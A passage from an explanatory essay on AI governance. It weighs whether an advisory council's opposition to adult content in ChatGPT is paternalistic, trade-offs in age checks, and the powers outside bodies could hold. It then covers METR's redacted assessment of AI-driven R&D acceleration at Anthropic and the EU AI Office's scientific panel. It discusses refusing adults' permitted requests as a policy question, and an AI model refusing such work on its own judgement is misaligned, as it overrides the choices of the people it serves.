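Brennan's principle is about power over other people, so it gives no reason to take away a choice that mainly affects the person making it. It therefore supports the teenagers much more than it supports a council that wants to overrule adults.

### The consenting adult

Suppose a 40-year-old woman wants to write erotic fiction with ChatGPT, even though she has read that some users become dependent on chatbots. If the council stopped her because it thought she would be better off without such chats, it would be acting paternalistically, which means overriding someone's choice for her own good.

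OpenAI could turn her down without being paternalistic, depending on its reason. A bookshop may decline to stock erotica because the owner dislikes it or fears for the shop's reputation, and OpenAI's investors had much the same worry. But the council warned about emotional dependence for the sake of the users themselves, so refusing on that ground is paternalistic and has to be defended as such.

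The mildest defence is that her choice is not really informed or voluntary. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill describes a man about to cross an unsafe bridge without knowing the danger. A bystander may pull him back, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. But if he knows the bridge is risky and still wants to cross, Mill thinks others should warn him and let him decide. Mill makes exceptions for children, people who are delirious, and people too excited or absorbed to think properly.

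That last exception could apply to someone who has spent ten hours a day with a chatbot for a month. It would justify stepping in when dependence appears, perhaps with breaks, limits on use or a referral to a counsellor. It would also justify warning people beforehand, although warning labels on flattering chatbots have changed people's opinions of the chatbots but not the chatbots' effect on them. None of this justifies refusing the 40-year-old from the start, because she is neither misinformed nor dependent.

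To refuse her, the council would have to defend overriding even a free and informed choice. Seat belt laws also override such choices, and many people accept them because they give drivers a lot of protection for little inconvenience. Refusing erotica is harder to defend this way. If one adult user in 200 became harmfully dependent (an invented figure), refusing everyone would spare 5,000 people in every million but deny erotica to the other 995,000, some of whom would miss it much more than others. Psychologists could help estimate how many people would become dependent, but their expertise wouldn't settle how much of other people's freedom it was worth giving up to protect them.

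The council could also claim to speak for what adults would want if they were well informed. But if most adults who want erotic chats still wanted them after hearing and discussing the evidence, the council would have to openly defend overruling them.

### The teenager let in by mistake

Suppose ChatGPT mistakes a 15-year-old for an adult. He may want the same chat as the 40-year-old and feel just as sure he can handle it. Stopping him is paternalistic in the everyday sense, since it is for his own good, but it needs no special defence. The argument for leaving competent adults alone never covered children, and Mill explicitly excluded them. OpenAI's principle does not cover him either, because OpenAI promises to treat adults like adults and puts teenagers' safety first. He got access because the system misjudged his age, not because anyone decided he should have it.

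Delaying adult mode until the age check improved would also have kept the 40-year-old waiting, but to protect the minor rather than for her own good. Even firm opponents of paternalism accept some limits on one person's freedom to protect someone else. A company that wants to sell her erotica has a duty to keep it away from him, just as a shop that sells whisky has to check ages.

Launching adult mode would also have made the age check's mistakes more serious. A teenager mistaken for an adult today gets fewer protections, but ChatGPT still restricts erotica. After the launch, the same mistake could give the teenager access to explicit sexual conversation. Better age estimates might not be enough, since *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* (2026) found that chatbots can estimate users' ages but take no action when they identify children.

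How many mistakes to accept is still partly a question of values. If OpenAI makes the age check stricter, it will mistake more adults for minors. The following example uses the reported 100 million minors, an assumed 700 million adults, and error rates that are invented except for the 12%.

| Setting | Minors taken for adults | Adults taken for minors |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 12 million (12%) | 35 million (5%) |
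| Strict | 3 million (3%) | 105 million (15%) |

The strict setting would keep out another 9 million minors and misclassify another 70 million adults as minors, or about eight adults for each minor. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, misclassified adults can regain full access by sending a selfie or an identity document to Persona, an outside company that deletes it within seven days. Many people would think it reasonable to ask eight adults for selfies to keep one teenager out. Someone who worries about leaks of identity documents, or who has none, might disagree.

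Neither the engineers who measure the error rates nor the psychologists who study the harm have a right to decide this trade-off. Parents have some authority over their own children, and legislatures can set a standard for all children, as several American states have done by requiring websites to check ages before showing adult material.

### What an advisory panel could be allowed to do

OpenAI gave its council only the power to advise. It could have given the council three others.

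| Power | What the council could have done in January 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Advise | Told OpenAI privately not to launch | The company can ignore it at little cost |
| Publish | Given its reasons to the public | The company may share less or choose tamer members |
| Delay | Held the launch until the age check met a standard | Repeated delays can amount to a veto |
| Veto | Stopped the launch altogether | A few people's values may bind everyone |

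Advice works best when the company shares its advisers' goal but lacks their knowledge, as with the wording of alerts to parents. It works less well when the advice is to give up a product, as when OpenAI heard the council's concerns about erotica and continued anyway.

Employees who object may be in a weaker position than outside advisers, because the company controls their jobs. Thubron reports in *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier* that OpenAI later fired a policy executive who had opposed adult mode. The company says it fired her over an allegation of sex discrimination, which she denies, and not over her opposition. Outsiders can't tell from this whether her opposition contributed to the firing, but other employees may wonder whether it did.

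A right to publish requires no authority over users, so Estlund's objection does not apply to it. Publishing also answers much of Lafont's objection, because people can examine reasons they have been given. The Wall Street Journal reported the council's opposition about two months after the January meeting, and the indefinite hold followed within weeks. Publicity may have had little to do with the hold, since staff and investors had reasons of their own. But if the council had published its opinion, parents would have known in January what it thought about minors and about adults, which they cannot learn from a leaked phrase about a "sexy suicide coach."

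A veto is the hardest power to justify giving the council. A veto over adults' use of erotica would let eight people whom OpenAI picked impose their view of a good life on hundreds of millions of users. One limited to protecting minors would be easier to defend, because it would enforce a duty the company already accepts. It would still be fragile if OpenAI could replace the members or change the rules whenever the council used its veto. A panel with statutory powers does not depend on the company's goodwill in this way.

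The power to delay fits the council's objection about minors well. The council could have held the launch for, say, six months, or until an independent test showed that the age check misclassified no more than an agreed share of minors as adults. If the system passed, the 40-year-old would get her chats, whatever the members thought of them. OpenAI's current hold has no condition or deadline, so neither adults who want the feature nor parents who fear it know what would end it. A council with the power to delay would have had to name an acceptable error rate in January, and parents, users and the company could then have debated it.

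## Outside evaluators who see evidence the public cannot

OpenAI's well-being council advised the company in private, and the public learned the council's views from newspapers. METR, a Berkeley non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, had more freedom when it examined Anthropic in 2026, because it could publish its conclusions whatever they were. But Anthropic could remove confidential evidence from the report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

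METR was looking into whether AI is speeding up its own development. If it is, dangerous abilities could appear before anyone has prepared for them. Those abilities would affect nearly everyone, but hardly anyone outside the company can check whether the speedup is happening.

### How METR reached its estimate

METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November, after working with the company for 11 weeks. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who quotes the assessment at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the evidence METR saw included test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and training efficiency, staff surveys, and documents about research that AI had done on its own. METR also interviewed about 15 key staff and met often with the two Anthropic researchers who knew most about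 measuring the acceleration.

The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. METR found that the scores of successive models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The podcast episode *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* is about recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI. In it, Rodriguez reports that METR repeated the calculation with other statistical methods, with other sets of tests, and with some models left out. Almost every version gave a figure of about two.

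METR was confident that computing power had not caused the acceleration, because Anthropic's computing power had not been growing any faster than before. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it had lasted. The timing suggested that AI was a cause, since the scores began to climb faster at about the time Claude became able to write code alone for hours. METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. On a simple reading, if the pace has doubled, AI supplies 80% of the increase, and without it Anthropic would be progressing 1.2 times as fast as before.

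Staff gave much higher figures for their own work. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls, people using the best internal model estimated they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), partly because staff had put little effort into their answers. METR had good reason to be wary, because in a trial it ran with experienced programmers (METR, 2025), AI tools made tasks take 19% longer while the programmers believed the tools were making them faster. Even someone who does write code 12 times as fast may be less than 12 times as productive, because they may still have to wait days for an experiment to finish.

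| Estimate | Whose | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | Toby Ord, a philosopher | The published scores, treating one large model as a one-off jump |
| 1.7 times | Anthropic, in the safety document for its Haiku 5.5 model | Test scores without the newest unreleased models |
| 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) | METR | Test scores with those models included |
| About 2 times (perhaps 1.3 to 3) | METR's overall judgement | All its evidence, including what Anthropic removed |

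These figures mainly cover tasks that are easy to mark, and METR warns that the index could therefore overstate real improvement. The period before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster.

A few months earlier, METR had tried to do without private data. Its July note (METR, 2026) used a public figure, an eightfold rise in the amount of code Anthropic produced. That rise was compatible with coding having become at least 23 times as fast if extra code was of little use without other work, or with a much smaller speed-up if extra code was very valuable. An outsider with only that figure could not tell which was right.

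### What Anthropic removed and why

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public. In return, METR could disclose how much access it had been given, whether Anthropic had redacted anything, and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Anthropic removed the detailed list of the data METR had seen, the analysis of possible bottlenecks, and most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure. METR's findings did depend on the redacted material. In a few cases, Anthropic had judged information too sensitive to show METR at all.

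METR acknowledged that the public would therefore have to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. METR had been in a better position with two earlier reports. In *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a study of four companies including Anthropic, METR stated that redacted information had not been important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it identified. For a report on the risk that its models would commit sabotage, Anthropic (2025) showed METR all the redacted text and asked it to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate.

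Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, defended the November redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He said that the details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive, and that publishing them risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but still thought Anthropic had made the right decision.

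### The dispute over the August risk report

Whether the pace had doubled also mattered to Anthropic because its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, sets a threshold for when AI has dramatically accelerated AI research. Roughly, the company counts the threshold as met if it observes or expects twice the rate of progress it would have had without AI, if automation could plausibly be a substantial cause, and if the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

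Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In the policy's example, more computing power and better algorithms each contribute a factor of 3 in a normal year, for a combined factor of 9. Two such years give 9 × 9 = 81, so a company progressing at double the rate would achieve a factor of 81 in one year. According to the policy, doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress.

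In its August risk report, Anthropic judged that it had not reached the threshold, but it was "less confident in this assessment" than before, SiliconANGLE reported. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic reported a speed-up of less than a factor of 2, while METR calculated 1.97 from Anthropic's private numbers. If those numbers describe the same period, Anthropic's statement was literally true. But a reader could as easily have taken it to mean 1.2, and an estimate of 1.97 with a margin of error this wide can't show that the true figure is below 2.

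METR published a separate review of the August report on the same day as its main assessment. It had compared the public report with a private version and other confidential data. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's finding that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". The redactions kept METR from giving more detailed estimates, so outsiders don't know how much the report understated the acceleration.

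On 10 November, Anthropic disclosed in a filing for its stock market launch that it had now met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. Anthropic therefore didn't concede that the August report was wrong, but the filing brought its public position much closer to METR's.

### Five ways to choose between experts

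A member of the public who reads both accounts can't repeat either calculation. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman suggests that when two experts disagree, a novice can look at their arguments, whether other experts agree with them, and their credentials, interests and track records.

**Arguments.** Goldman doubts that novices can often judge an expert's argument directly, since it may rest on claims they can't assess. They may do better by watching how each side answers objections. Ord's objection is a good test of this approach. One model, Mythos, came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for this, Ord gets a speed-up of only 1.4. Rodriguez reports the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris's reply that the test scores are not METR's main reason for its conclusion,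 just the part Anthropic didn't redact. The reply may be correct, but it ends the public debate because outsiders can't object to evidence they haven't seen. Redaction therefore does more damage to this way of judging experts than to any other.

Several specialists have changed their minds and now agree with METR. Ryan Greenblatt, another safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year and now says he was seriously wrong. Goldman warns that extra supporters add little evidence if they would have agreed whether or not the claim was true. As with the biosecurity forecasts, the experts' independence matters more than their number.

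Greenblatt's support carries some weight because he could have rejected a weak report. But he changed his mind because of METR's work, not separate evidence. The economist Karthik Tadepalli offers more independent support. He used public data to check METR's result, expecting to cast doubt on it, but ended up convinced. Epoch AI also found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capabilities. But it studied the whole field and traced the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Its result therefore does not confirm a later doubling at Anthropic.

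The people best placed to confirm the finding work at Anthropic. McCandlish has seen the full evidence and wrote that many of METR's conclusions match his own. Without the redactions, dozens of other researchers could have looked for mistakes.

Redaction hardly affects the evidence about credentials, but that evidence doesn't much favour either METR or Anthropic. METR has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and gives technical help to the European AI Office. Anthropic's researchers know their own data better than any outsider could. No profession licenses people to measure AI acceleration, and METR's reputation comes partly from being chosen by the companies it evaluates.

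**Interests.** METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for evaluations, although companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free. METR would struggle to do this work if companies stopped inviting it, so it has a reason to avoid offending them. It may also have a reason to find something alarming. In August, METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months for work that includes tracking recursive self-improvement, and donors may be more willing to pay for that tracking if the danger looks close.

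Anthropic has more at stake, and its interests conflict. Rapid progress would appeal to investors, and the company was weeks from selling its shares. But meeting the threshold calls for expensive precautions, including security research aimed at the world's best-resourced attackers and logs of all critical AI development. Once the threshold is met, the policy also calls for outside review by someone "disinterested". METR fits that description much better than Anthropic does, but it is not entirely disinterested because it needs access.

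Redaction makes the company's interests matter more, because the company decided what the public could see and readers would normally suspect it of hiding the most embarrassing evidence. According to Rodriguez, however, the hidden evidence made METR take the doubling more seriously, so on balance it seems to support the published conclusion, though readers have to take METR's word for that too.

Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be a novice's best evidence. Someone who can't follow an astronomer's calculations can still see whether the predicted eclipse happens. METR has a record of criticising Anthropic without always reaching the more alarming conclusion. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, though METR agreed with that conclusion. It criticised the report for relying on a staff survey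 with problems such as a small sample and the way the questions were framed. METR has also been wrong. Mowshowitz points out that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration.

Outsiders will be able to check some of the November findings later. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress within 12 months, though it was not confident about this, and by late 2027 outsiders should have a fair idea whether it was right. They may never be able to check other findings. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic did not intend to release one of the internal models whose scores METR used. If progress slows, the public won't be able to tell which part of the hidden analysis was wrong.

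METR is the better guide to whether the August report understated the acceleration. It saw both versions of the report and had no shares to sell, and Anthropic's later filing supports its view more than it undermines it. The general claim of a marked speed-up also has some independent support. But almost no public evidence bears on the 80% figure, which is best treated as an informed guess by people who admit they are unsure and disagree among themselves.

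### When secrecy is justified

There are good reasons for secrecy, even when it leaves a report heavily redacted. If a particular research method explains the acceleration, publishing it could help every other developer go faster, including those with weaker safeguards. Publishing METR's finding in full would then worsen the danger it describes. A company that could not redact might also refuse to admit outside evaluators, and the public would know less than it does now. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them if they were necessary to get the report.

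Even showing secrets to an evaluator carries some risk, because an organisation that holds several companies' secrets is an attractive target. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its public-facing systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive in either case.

These arguments justify keeping a research method from competitors, but not from everyone. A second group of evaluators bound by the same confidentiality could read the full report without revealing anything to a rival. The roadmap argument also doesn't cover every number. For instance, publishing a range for how far the August report fell short would probably teach competitors very little. The commercial argument is weaker still, because a company can call almost any unflattering figure commercially sensitive.

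Outsiders can't tell how many redactions fall into each category, and only Anthropic has had to decide. It could go back to its 2025 practice of asking METR whether each redaction is appropriate, and publish the answers. METR could then report, say, that nine of ten redactions protected research methods and that it saw no good reason for the tenth. Mowshowitz endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's more forceful suggestion that Congress subpoena the company.

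### The European Union's scientific panel

Article 68 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, provides for a scientific panel of independent experts to support the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose AI models. The Commission set detailed rules for the panel in March 2025 and invited applications that summer for 60 places with renewable two-year terms.

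The Commission selects the members, who must have current scientific or technical expertise in AI and be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. It must also ensure a fair balance of gender and geography. Each member publicly declares their interests, must keep confidential information secret, and may not take instructions from anyone. These rules are stricter than any that apply to METR, but they shrink the pool of candidates, since many of the people who know most about the latest models work for the companies that build them.

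The panel's most distinctive power is the qualified alert, described in Article 90. It works roughly as follows.

1. The panel comes to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at the level of the Union, or that it meets the Act's conditions for a model with systemic risk. One sign of the latter is that its training used more than 10^25 computing operations.
2. If the panel needs information from the company, it can send the Commission a reasoned request. The Commission may then demand the information, provided this is necessary and proportionate.
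3. The panel sends the AI Office an alert that names a contact at the company and sets out the facts and its reasons for concern.
4. The Commission informs the AI Board, which represents the member states, and may then investigate. It can require documents, question the company and test the model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, including members of the panel.
5. If the investigation finds a serious risk, the Commission can require the company to reduce it, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

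A company that refuses access, or gives misleading answers to a formal request, can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers began to apply in August 2026.

Suppose the panel suspected that a chatbot could guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. Under Article 90, it could raise an alert without proof, as long as it had reason to suspect this. That is sensible when the proof is on the company's computers. But the Commission could read the alert and do nothing, because under the article it "may" use its powers but does not have to.

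| | METR at Anthropic | EU scientific panel |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Invited by the company it assessed | Chosen by the Commission from applicants |
| Payment | Donations, plus free model access and tokens from companies | Fees from public authorities |
| Access | Very broad, but the company could refuse | None of its own, but the Commission can compel companies |
| Power to publish | Free to publish conclusions, but not confidential evidence | Article 90 sends alerts to the AI Office and does not require publication |
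| Duty to answer | None that METR could enforce | Companies must answer the Commission, which need not act on an alert |

The companies neither choose nor pay the panel's members, so the panel is better protected from them than from the Commission, which does both and also receives the alerts. The Commission sells no product, but it may have political reasons to avoid a quarrel with a large American company. METR's freedom to publish is therefore valuable. Anthropic could not stop it from announcing that the August report had understated the acceleration, whereas the public might never learn of a panel alert that the Commission ignored.

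A duty to reply would improve both arrangements with little extra work. When the Commission decides not to investigate, it could be required to give the panel written reasons within a fixed period and to publish as much of them as confidentiality allows. Anthropic could promise its evaluators the same. A duty to reply would not guarantee a better decision. Amsterdam's rules required the city to consider its Participation Council's advice explicitly, and the city still went ahead with Smart Check. But journalists, rival experts and legislators would at least have the published reasons to examine.

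The two arrangements could also offset each other's weaknesses. METR can't raise a qualified alert, but the panel could cite METR's published conclusions as grounds for suspicion and ask the Commission to demand the evidence that Anthropic removed. Officials bound by confidentiality could then read it without revealing it to competitors. How far this would work for unreleased models is uncertain, because the Act mainly covers models placed on the European market, and much of METR's evidence concerns models Anthropic has used only internally.
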